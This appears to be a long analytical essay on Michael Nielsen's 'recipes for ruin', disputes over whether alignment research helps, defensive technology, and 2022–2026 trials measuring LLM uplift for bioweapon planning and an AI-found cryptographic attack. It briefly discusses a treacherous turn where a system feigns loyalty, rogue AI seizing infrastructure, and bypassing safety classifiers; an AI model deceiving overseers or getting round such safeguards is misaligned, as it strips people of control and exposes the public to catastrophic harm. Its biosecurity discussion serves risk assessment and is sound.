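The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom states that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Still, their results depend heavily on his choice to count only the interests of people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that for their sake even a very long delay could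 be worthwhile if it made disaster less likely. He had planned to include that perspective, but the online version of the paper says he left it for future work, "which might never get done".

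## Michael Nielsen's recipes for ruin and the dispute over AI alignment

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general, but Michael Nielsen came to the subject through AI. In 2023 he set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the existential risk from ASI, but it took him several months. The phrase "recipe for ruin" comes from the notes he published on 18 September. He had already written an online book on neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, and had taken part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015. He then stopped working on neural networks, and recalled in 2026 that he couldn't shake a feeling that the long-run effects of AI might be terrible.

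In December 2023 Nielsen wrote that he had developed the idea of recipes for ruin largely before reading Bostrom's paper. He had mentioned the vulnerable world hypothesis in September, so he knew of it, but he had not yet studied it closely. In April 2025 he described Bostrom's hypothesis as the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, but he corrected this in a postscript in June. A recipe for ruin has to be cheap and easy, whereas the technology in Bostrom's hypothesis can be expensive and difficult, like missiles that tempt a superpower to strike first. Discovering a recipe for ruin would therefore prove Bostrom right, but his hypothesis could be true even if no such recipe exists.

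### Questions for an oracle

Nielsen's best-known question to his all-knowing oracle is about the bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare. He also asked stranger ones, such as whether some arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world if anybody made it, and whether a single electron could.

People who argue about ASI often give it godlike powers, and sceptics then stop listening. Nielsen used the oracle because he wanted to settle whether a recipe for ruin is possible before anyone asked whether an ASI could find it. Someone can believe in ASI but think there are no recipes to find, or believe that recipes exist but think no machine will be clever enough to discover them.

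A single electron could probably do terrible damage if it had enough energy. Nielsen imagined one with 10^60 electronvolts, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 13 million years. When he asked on Twitter what would happen if it were aimed at the Earth, even people with relevant expertise disagreed, because a good answer might need a theory of gravity that nobody has. The example is something of a cheat, since somebody would have to supply that energy, so he limited the electron to a million electronvolts, roughly a millionth of the energy of a flying mosquito.

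A small amount of energy can do a lot of harm by releasing energy that is already stored. When a match starts a forest fire, almost all of the fire's energy comes from the forest.

### Ice-nine and the argument from chance

Ice-nine, the fictional ice that freezes every sea it touches, would also need no large source of energy. Vonnegut reportedly got the idea from his brother Bernard, who had heard it from the chemist Irving Langmuir. Both scientists worked on cloud seeding, a real process in which a sprinkling of particles makes cloud droplets freeze.

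A common rebuttal is that if ice-nine were possible, it would already have formed. Water molecules have been colliding in the oceans for billions of years, and one chance seed would have been enough. Nielsen finds this reassuring about ice-nine forming by accident, but not about someone designing it. Random motion produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, while a person who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. He thinks the same is true of weapons generally, which seldom appear by chance and usually come from a search guided by understanding.

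A rough calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose each molecule in a seed crystal can sit in ten different ways (an invented number) and only one combination works. A seed of 100 molecules then has 10^100 possible arrangements. The oceans contain about 5 × 10^46 molecules. If each had started a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, fewer than 10^76 arrangements would have occurred, so the right one would almost certainly not have formed. On the same assumptions, though, any seed of fewer than about 75 molecules would already have formed. Real molecules also settle into stable patterns more readily than random shuffling would suggest, which makes the argument from chance stronger than these figures imply.

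Drug manufacturers have faced a mild version of the problem. In 1998, about two years after the HIV drug ritonavir went on sale, a more stable crystal form of it appeared. The new form dissolved poorly, and stray seeds of it made the original very hard to produce, so the company had to withdraw its capsules. Ice-nine remains very unlikely, because two years of one company's output is a tiny sample compared with an ocean. The argument from chance is much weaker for substances and organisms that have had little time to arise naturally.

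### Oxygen, magnesium and fire

Nielsen thinks something a little like ice-nine has already happened. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air contained only traces of oxygen. Then some bacteria evolved a way to use sunlight that released oxygen as waste. This gave them a much better source of energy, and the oxygen very likely poisoned many other organisms. Nielsen calls this perhaps the first victory of a grey goo. The comparison supports his claim that something microscopic can remake a planet. It is weaker evidence that this can happen quickly, since the change took many millions of years. The evidence for a mass extinction is also indirect, because microbes leave few fossils.

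He also imagined a planet whose inhabitants don't know they are in danger. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin coating of inert oxide. Nobody there has seen a fire. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take the oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so a flame that got through the coating might spread from grain to grain across the planet. The inhabitants would find the idea of such a fire absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which it would be very easy to start.

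Nielsen admits that he has not done the detailed calculations. The argument from chance also weakens the example, because lightning or a meteorite might have lit the sand long before anyone evolved to study it. Still, the example shows that a recipe can seem impossible to everybody until shortly before somebody discovers it.

Nielsen's prototype of a recipe for ruin is fire on Earth. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause many deaths and billions of dollars of damage, though many people feel that cheap and easy actions can't have such enormous effects. Nielsen cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Together these came to about 1.9 per cent of the economy. His later figure of more than $300 billion a year for fire safety seems to be the sum of the spending and the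 losses. He thinks fire might itself have been a recipe for ruin if the air had contained much more oxygen.

An optimist could also cite these figures. Starting a fire costs little, almost everyone has the means, and some people want to burn things down, yet cities survive because they have building codes, alarms and fire brigades. But people had thousands of years to develop these defences, and most fires destroy one building. A danger that spread worldwide the first time would give people no chance to learn from smaller disasters.

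Nielsen calls a recipe dominant if it would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment. One example, which he considers implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be never to develop the science that led to it.

### Four hopes and three barriers

If a recipe exists, several more things have to go wrong before it does any harm. If any one of the four hopes that Nielsen listed comes true, there is no disaster, so all four have to fail:

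P(disaster) = P(a recipe exists) × P(ASI finds it) × P(safeguards fail) × P(somebody uses it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For illustration, if each is 50 per cent, the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. If each is 80 per cent, it is about 41 per cent. The last two probabilities will probably rise over time, because safeguards have to work on every system anyone builds, and each person who learns the recipe is another person who might use it.

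Nielsen has strong doubts about all four hopes but declines to give a "probability of doom". He thinks the phrase encourages fatalism about an outcome that depends on what people choose to do.

Three barriers might keep an ASI from finding a recipe for ruin. Some problems may be too hard for it to solve by thinking. Others require resources. Physicists, however clever, needed a giant particle accelerator to search for the Higgs boson. Still others require experiments. For example, nobody could deduce from the laws of physics alone that human cells use DNA.

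The need for experiments is less of a barrier in fields that already have an accurate theory. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, was wholly new, but its inventors found it by thinking about existing ideas in computing. Nielsen expects that present theories contain many more such surprises, though they can be very hard to extract. In 2023 he knew of nobody who had derived the ordinary equations for flowing water from the quantum mechanics of its molecules.

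Nielsen once wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have arrived at nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that it could have inferred just from the Sun that very large explosions were possible, since no fuel then known could explain why the Sun kept shining. That would have been a valuable hint, but physicists still needed decades of laboratory work to find out which metal to use.

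If these barriers matter, an ASI should find recipes sooner in physics or computing than in biology. This is mildly reassuring, because the most plausible candidates today are biological. But an ASI could also learn from past experiments, as AlphaFold did from measurements that scientists had collected over decades.

### Why the danger is hard to argue about

Nielsen thought the arguments both for and against existential risk from ASI were rather poor. At first he blamed the people making them, but he later decided that the subject itself was partly responsible, because of three problems he calls "persuasion paradoxes".

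The most convincing case for the danger would describe a route to catastrophe step by step, and publishing it would make the catastrophe more likely. A very strong case would also lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would fail. If physicists had shown in the early 1940s that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. And if a person can describe a route in detail, finding it does not take a superhuman intelligence, so the route is little evidence that ASI poses a special danger.

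Nielsen faced the first paradox himself. In a January 2026 talk he discussed specific viruses that might cause a pandemic, but he cut this part from the published text, even though it was all public knowledge. He remarked that critics can dismiss a warning without details as vague and one with details as irresponsible.

The paradoxes would make a false alarm hard to check, just as they would a true one. Nielsen accepts this and adds that they also make it harder to argue that the risk is small, because a lack of detailed scenarios is then poor evidence of safety. Still, the paradoxes allow for more evidence than he suggests. The scientists who warned about mirror life persuaded many of their colleagues without telling anyone how to make it. Szilard and Einstein gave President Roosevelt their reasons in private.

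When evidence is scarce, people rely on intuition, which Nielsen thinks comes largely from their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing things, so recipes for ruin seem plausible to many of them. Economists have had less of that experience. For most of his life, Nielsen believed in what he now calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the opposite of Bostrom's. He has also met people who refuse to consider the question, and so in practice act as if the world were friendly.

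Nielsen's favourite example of a confident sceptic who was wrong is Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But his mistake is a reason to doubt expert intuition in general, including that of physicists who expect nature to contain a recipe for ruin.

### The case against putting alignment first

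In September 2023 Nielsen was torn about alignment research, because it seemed to be the only way to build safe systems but also seemed to bring dangerous ones closer. By April 2025, when he gave the talk *ASI existential risk*, he had largely decided that alignment should not be the main goal.

Nielsen argues that deep understanding is always dual use, so an ASI that knows enough biology to cure most diseases also knows enough to create new ones. Whether this power went to the machine's owner or stayed with a rogue machine, far more destructive power would exist than before. Nielsen therefore regards the power as the basic danger and loss of control as one form of it. He thinks the usual emphasis on rogue machines has misled two groups. People who find a machine rebellion far-fetched conclude that ASI poses no existential risk, while people who fear one go to work on alignment, which in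 his view speeds up the arrival of ASI.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the safety researcher Paul Christiano helped develop from the mid-2010s. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. RLHF helped make ChatGPT polite and useful. Microsoft had released a chatbot called Tay without such training in 2016, and Twitter users soon got it to repeat racial slurs. Nielsen thinks AI would have remained a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay. He compares alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

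Nielsen calls such work market-supplied safety, meaning safety that companies provide because it helps their business. Markets supply it well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see its cause. Flying, for example, has become about 50 times safer per passenger in 50 years. Markets supply safety badly when the harm is slow, hidden or spread over everyone.

Refrigerators show both sides of this. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for the owner but damaged the ozone layer, and it took international agreements in the 1980s to phase them out. Nielsen expects something similar from AI, with companies making their systems pleasant and helpful while the systems gain dangerous abilities that no customer complains about.

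He also doubts that alignment can last. People broadly agree on what it means to understand nature, but not on which truths an AI should withhold, and armies, companies and open-source groups will set different limits. Most of the methods for building a well-behaved system can also be used to build a badly behaved one, and they keep getting cheaper. Nielsen compares elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if the cook gets one slightly wrong. Everybody would have to live on this soup, and many cooks would be making it.

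### From hypothesis to problem

Some readers took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align AI at all. In the postscript of June 2025, he replied by comparing alignment to arm strength for a swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help, but a swimmer who only lifted weights would end up slower. Nielsen regards alignment as useful only as far as it serves the larger goal of keeping people safe from what ASI makes possible.

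In the same postscript, he wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely. He said he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong. He suggested that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. But he admitted that even people working on defences will increasingly need AI tools, which will strengthen the companies that sell them.

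In February 2026 Nielsen replaced the vulnerable world hypothesis with the "vulnerable world problem". He thinks it more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true, because that vulnerability changes with technology and institutions. Most possible technologies will never exist, so it matters which ones people choose to look for. Cremer and Kemp had made a similar criticism of Bostrom's urn.

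In the same essay he separates technical alignment, or work on the AI system, from external alignment, or work on everything around it. People deal with fire in the second way, by changing buildings, laws and habits rather than by inventing matches that can't burn down houses. He calls a powerful and stably aligned AI "an oxymoron".

The comparison with matches is good but incomplete. Unlike a match, an AI system can refuse a harmful request and grant a harmless one, and a company that runs it on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. The comparison fits best when the system's files are public and anyone can retrain it.

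Nielsen claims that alignment is not enough and that alignment research has done net harm. The first claim follows almost directly from the possibility that an obedient machine could have an owner who wants to kill people. The second is much harder to show because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies with a good language model and a strong wish to sell it might soon have found another way to make it polite. Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF had sped up AI only modestly. Nielsen found his essay thoughtful but unconvincing, and neither of them can test what would have happened without RLHF. The charge also has less force now than it would have had in 2017, because AI companies have become so large that one more researcher would barely speed them up.

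### Objections from readers and from Steve Byrnes

A commenter on an online copy of Nielsen's essay suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. The commenter thought an ASI could recognise such technologies in time, since people had foreseen the dangers of the nuclear chain reaction and mirror life well in advance. An aligned ASI could presumably help with defence too.

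Nielsen answers that other people would build systems without the principle. This is convincing if many groups can build an ASI at about the same time, but less so if the first careful developer has a long lead and uses it to strengthen defences. The reader's examples are also selective, since nobody foresaw the extra reaction at Castle Bravo, and the mousepox researchers had thought a deadlier virus unlikely.

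The same reader pointed out that AI could wipe people out without any special technology. If companies put AI systems in charge of robots, power stations and food supplies, those systems could one day act together and cut people off. Nielsen does not deny that this could happen, and he counts rogue ASI as a kind of recipe for ruin even though it would probably be expensive.

The reader's argument is stronger here. Hiding dangerous knowledge and improving vaccines would do little against machines that already ran the infrastructure, while alignment would do a great deal. Another comment in the thread makes the same point, that whether people can control ASI may not determine whether there is a risk, but it does affect how to avert it.

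A third objection is that only biotechnology and nanotechnology could plausibly produce a recipe for ruin, unless physicists are deeply wrong about the laws of nature. Even if so, most of the worry remains, because one recipe in biology would be enough. A surprise also wouldn't have to break any known law, just as fire on the magnesium planet doesn't.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raised what may be the most serious difficulty. If one ASI became so dominant that nothing could challenge it, a situation Bostrom calls a singleton, everybody's future would depend on that system's aims. Byrnes concluded that in this scenario alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen's worry about rival builders would also disappear, since the dominant system could stop them.

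Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a lesser goal and that the market will keep supplying plenty of it, so an extra person can do more good elsewhere. He added that alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely to ever happen but brought it closer in time, and he called the issue complicated.

The reply fits poorly with his own account of markets. Companies supply the kind of alignment customers notice, such as politeness and following instructions. The risk that a future system would turn disloyal once nobody could switch it off is slow, hidden and shared by everyone, so by his reasoning the market should neglect it. Bostrom's treacherous turn makes the problem worse, because a system that only pretended to be loyal might be an excellent product. Nielsen's advice is therefore sound for research that mainly improves products, but it gives little reason to avoid research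 on deception or on controlling systems cleverer than their makers.

Another commenter argued that stronger defences only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI could be a lasting solution. Someone replied that such an ASI would have to override existing governments, which would resist. Much the same difficulty applied to Good's and Yudkowsky's protective machines.

### Defensive acceleration and coceleration

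Nielsen says he wishes he knew what to do instead, but he favours several proposals that build on Bostrom's differential technological development. The best known is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, that help people defend themselves without giving a central authority more power. He observed that mountains had helped places like Switzerland stay free by making them easier to defend than to attack, and he hoped technology could give everyone a similar advantage.

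Many of these projects are worthwhile even if no recipe for ruin exists. Clean air, for example, also prevents colds. But the approach depends on defence being possible, so it would fail against a dominant recipe. Buterin saw that defence might not be enough against ASI. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

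He also hoped that brain implants might let people keep up with machines. Nielsen is wary of such implants because a person with superhuman abilities could find and use a recipe for ruin as easily as a computer could.

Someone also has to pay for defence. Nielsen noted that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had explained how to make safety profitable when its benefits go to everybody. One of his suggestions is an "AI danger tax", under which companies would pay for the harm their systems might do to others. Setting the rate would be extremely difficult. Three American administrations estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200, and carbon dioxide is far better understood than ASI. For a system able to kill everyone, the right tax would be practically unlimited, which amounts to a ban.

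Nielsen calls his general approach "coceleration", which means developing safety and new abilities together while keeping safety well supplied. He offers it as an alternative to both racing ahead and stopping. The safety condition matters most, but he has not said who would judge whether it was met or what would happen to a company that went ahead without meeting it. Nielsen acknowledges that stopping might still be right. He has also sketched a "precautionary world" that radically slows down AI, synthetic biology and other destabilising technologies, but not worked it out in detail.

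### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen's most original proposal is a response to Bostrom's high-tech panopticon. He agrees that safety usually requires detecting trouble early, as smoke alarms and nuclear inspectors do, but he thinks surveillance under existing forms of government could be as bad as the disaster it is meant to prevent. So he asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting privacy and other freedoms at least as well as they are protected today. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where those are possible.

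His main example is the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make about 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA belong to a consortium whose members check customers and compare their orders with a list of known dangers. This screening creates new risks, because the companies learn what their customers are working on and keep the records for at least eight years, and the list itself might interest an attacker.

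Cryptography could reduce these risks. A screening service can check an encrypted DNA order without learning what it contains, and can keep the list of dangerous sequences secret from the companies that rely on it. The order can also stay in a sealed record. If an unknown disease appeared later, an independent authority could open the matching record under something like a search warrant. A project called SecureDNA has built a prototype that does some of this. Researchers have proposed a similar idea for nuclear inspections, which would let inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

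These methods make some abuses technically impossible, so citizens have to rely less on the good behaviour of officials. That is an improvement on Bostrom's "freedom officers", but citizens must still trust whoever decides what goes on the list and when to issue a warrant.

Recognising the danger is harder still. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general who could inspect the Manhattan Project but knew no modern physics. The general would see that the project was important but not that it was building a bomb. People watching an ASI's users might likewise fail to recognise a threat, and then they could not put it on any list.

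Nielsen calls provably beneficial surveillance an idea of last resort. It works best where people have to pass through a checkpoint, as when they order DNA from a company. If a recipe needed only ordinary household materials, there would be no checkpoint, and catching someone who followed it would require surveillance inside people's homes. Nobody has yet designed a system that could do this and would be safe from misuse by a tyrant.

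## Tests of whether AI supplies dangerous knowledge, 2022 to 2026

Nielsen's warnings were mostly about AI systems that did not exist yet. From 2022, researchers began to measure how much existing systems help people find or make weapons. These tests cover only part of the worry. They can show whether a system helps beginners follow methods that experts already know, and whether it can discover something new in a field where discovery is safe.

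### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses machine learning to look for medicines. Its software proposes molecules and scores them, rewarding likely benefits and penalizing likely toxicity. While preparing a talk for a Swiss conference, the company's scientists changed the software to reward toxicity instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that in under six hours the software listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to find drugs.

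Nobody made the molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction, and some may be impossible to make. Within weeks, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the alarm unreasonable and said that the world already had enough chemical weapons. This is a good objection as far as terrorists are concerned. Aum Shinrikyo already knew of a suitable nerve agent and failed because it could not run a factory, so a list of new ones would not have helped. But the experiment is an unusually clear case of dual use, since the scientists changed little except which results the software scored as good.

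### The first trials with people

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, concern shifted to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because they can explain a procedure to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. Sceptics replied that anyone could already find the same information with a search engine. Researchers could test this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people with an LLM and the internet perform than people with only the internet.

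Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND ran one of the first such trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack in an invented scenario, and experts graded how likely each plan was to work. Teams with chatbots did not do significantly better than teams without them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, reports 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for this one. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large 64 per cent of the time.

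Fifteen teams are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Even if the researchers had divided them as evenly as possible, they could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the average difference in height between men and women. The teams also used chatbots that sometimes refused to answer, so the trial didn't measure how much the underlying models could have helped without safeguards.

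OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) avoided some of these problems. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology, using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The two trials are good evidence that the models of 2023 did not turn amateurs into competent planners, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit, and neither involved laboratory work.

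### Turning the worry into a threshold

Companies have to decide how to release a model while the evidence is incomplete. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protections the company must then have in place. A model crosses the most relevant threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic later noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published somewhat similar policies within months.

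In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy allowed it to apply them because it could no longer show that the model was comfortably below the threshold. Press accounts nevertheless sometimes implied that the model had proved dangerous.

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In a trial of an earlier model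 the same year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. Separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. The company pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. To protect the weights, it limits how fast data can leave its computers. The file of weights is so large that copying it at the limited speed would give security staff time to notice.

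Judge Warren used similar reasoning in the *Progressive* case, when he gave more weight to the worst outcome than to the evidence that it was likely. Anthropic's precaution was much easier to justify, because its burden was small and fell mostly on people asking about weapons. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and judges the results. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had still not defined the next level, ASL-4, although it had promised to do so by the time its models reached ASL-3.

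### Better than virologists on paper

SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, wrote 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong, meant to test the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of virologists in early 2025 on questions from their own specialities.

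Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the results had shocked his team at first. He came to suspect that people call this kind of knowledge tacit because it involves more scattered facts than they can remember without years of experience to connect them. An LLM trained on thousands of papers and laboratory forums does not have that limitation. If he is right, some of the knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked could have been put into words.

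In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, novices with LLMs scored only 28 per cent.

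The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. By then there was good evidence that chatbots could provide more information than a search engine could find, but nobody had shown that a beginner could carry out their instructions.

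### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete five tasks, using a harmless virus, that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that would normally block some answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

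The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Both groups did much worse than anybody had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The LLM group did better on other measures, leading at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible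 range from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, a modest benefit is therefore likely, though there may be none, and a fourfold gain like the one on written tasks is very unlikely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a future trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. They evidently regarded a lack of laboratory skill as only one of several barriers to attacks.

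### Why the bench results were so much worse

Experts write the questions in a written test and include the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and judge whether the answer makes sense. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph to a model. The heaviest users of LLMs were no more successful at growing cells than the rest. Both the LLM group and the other group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Watching somebody handle cells probably teaches things that a written description does not.

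A later study of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the barrier is more temporary than this implies. It examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a stage that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who reached this stage, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had asked for several pieces, some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded.

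The success rate in the lab was therefore as high as 41 per cent among people who had a workable plan. That figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been the most careful. Still, the LLMs had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. Better models can remove this kind of obstacle within a year, but novices still need practice to improve their manual skills.

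SecureBio's scientists also argue that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and hold that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic skills. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, disagrees, pointing out that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each give:

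0.5^7 ≈ 0.008, or less than 1 per cent

The arithmetic is right, but it allows only one try at each step. Somebody who could attempt each step three times, with the same chance every time, would have an 87.5 per cent chance of passing each one and about a 39 per cent chance of passing all seven. But real attempts are not independent, because a person who misunderstands a step tends to fail it repeatedly in the same way. A good adviser would make a difference at such a step, but the models of 2025 often gave the wrong advice there.

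### Newer models and better-trained users

No comparable laboratory trial has yet reported results for the models of late 2026, so the evidence about them comes mainly from written plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with 33 participants who had doctorates in biology. Plans made with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for plans made with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the one OpenAI found in 2024, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

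Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, instead of with the internet. Novices drafted plans, and experts looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing with another model makes sense for measuring how much danger one more release adds. But if every company does this, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so somebody also needs to keep comparing new models with the internet alone.

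AI systems may also reduce the need for people to do laboratory work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that AI agents outperformed the typical expert on some tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation, and that systems built on LLMs have planned and run physical experiments themselves. The automated equipment is still expensive and limited, and most of it belongs to companies that can refuse customers.

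Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices. A trained virologist asks better questions, recognises bad answers and already knows how to handle cells. Few people have these skills, and most of them do not want to hurt anybody, but AI could make one of them dangerous much sooner than it could a beginner. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps skilled people.

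### The HAWK attack and the search for unknown recipes

All the trials with people concern methods that somebody already knows. The clearest test of whether AI can find unknown methods comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to be safe even from quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges.

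Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK could use it in an attack. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, but another made it work. This cut the estimated effort needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on how to organise the work.

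No product used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it within a week (Wetmore 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The attack did no damage, but it is strong evidence for Nielsen's suspicion that existing theories contain surprises nobody has found. It also shows that an AI system can supply most of the expertise needed to make a discovery, not only to follow instructions. The discovery cost ten times the budget of Nielsen's imaginary teenager, but the price of computing for a given ability has tended to fall quickly.

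None of Nielsen's three barriers to discovery applied. The problem was within the model's reach, and solving it required no special equipment and no physical experiments. Anyone can check the attack by running it. Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, is too slow to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

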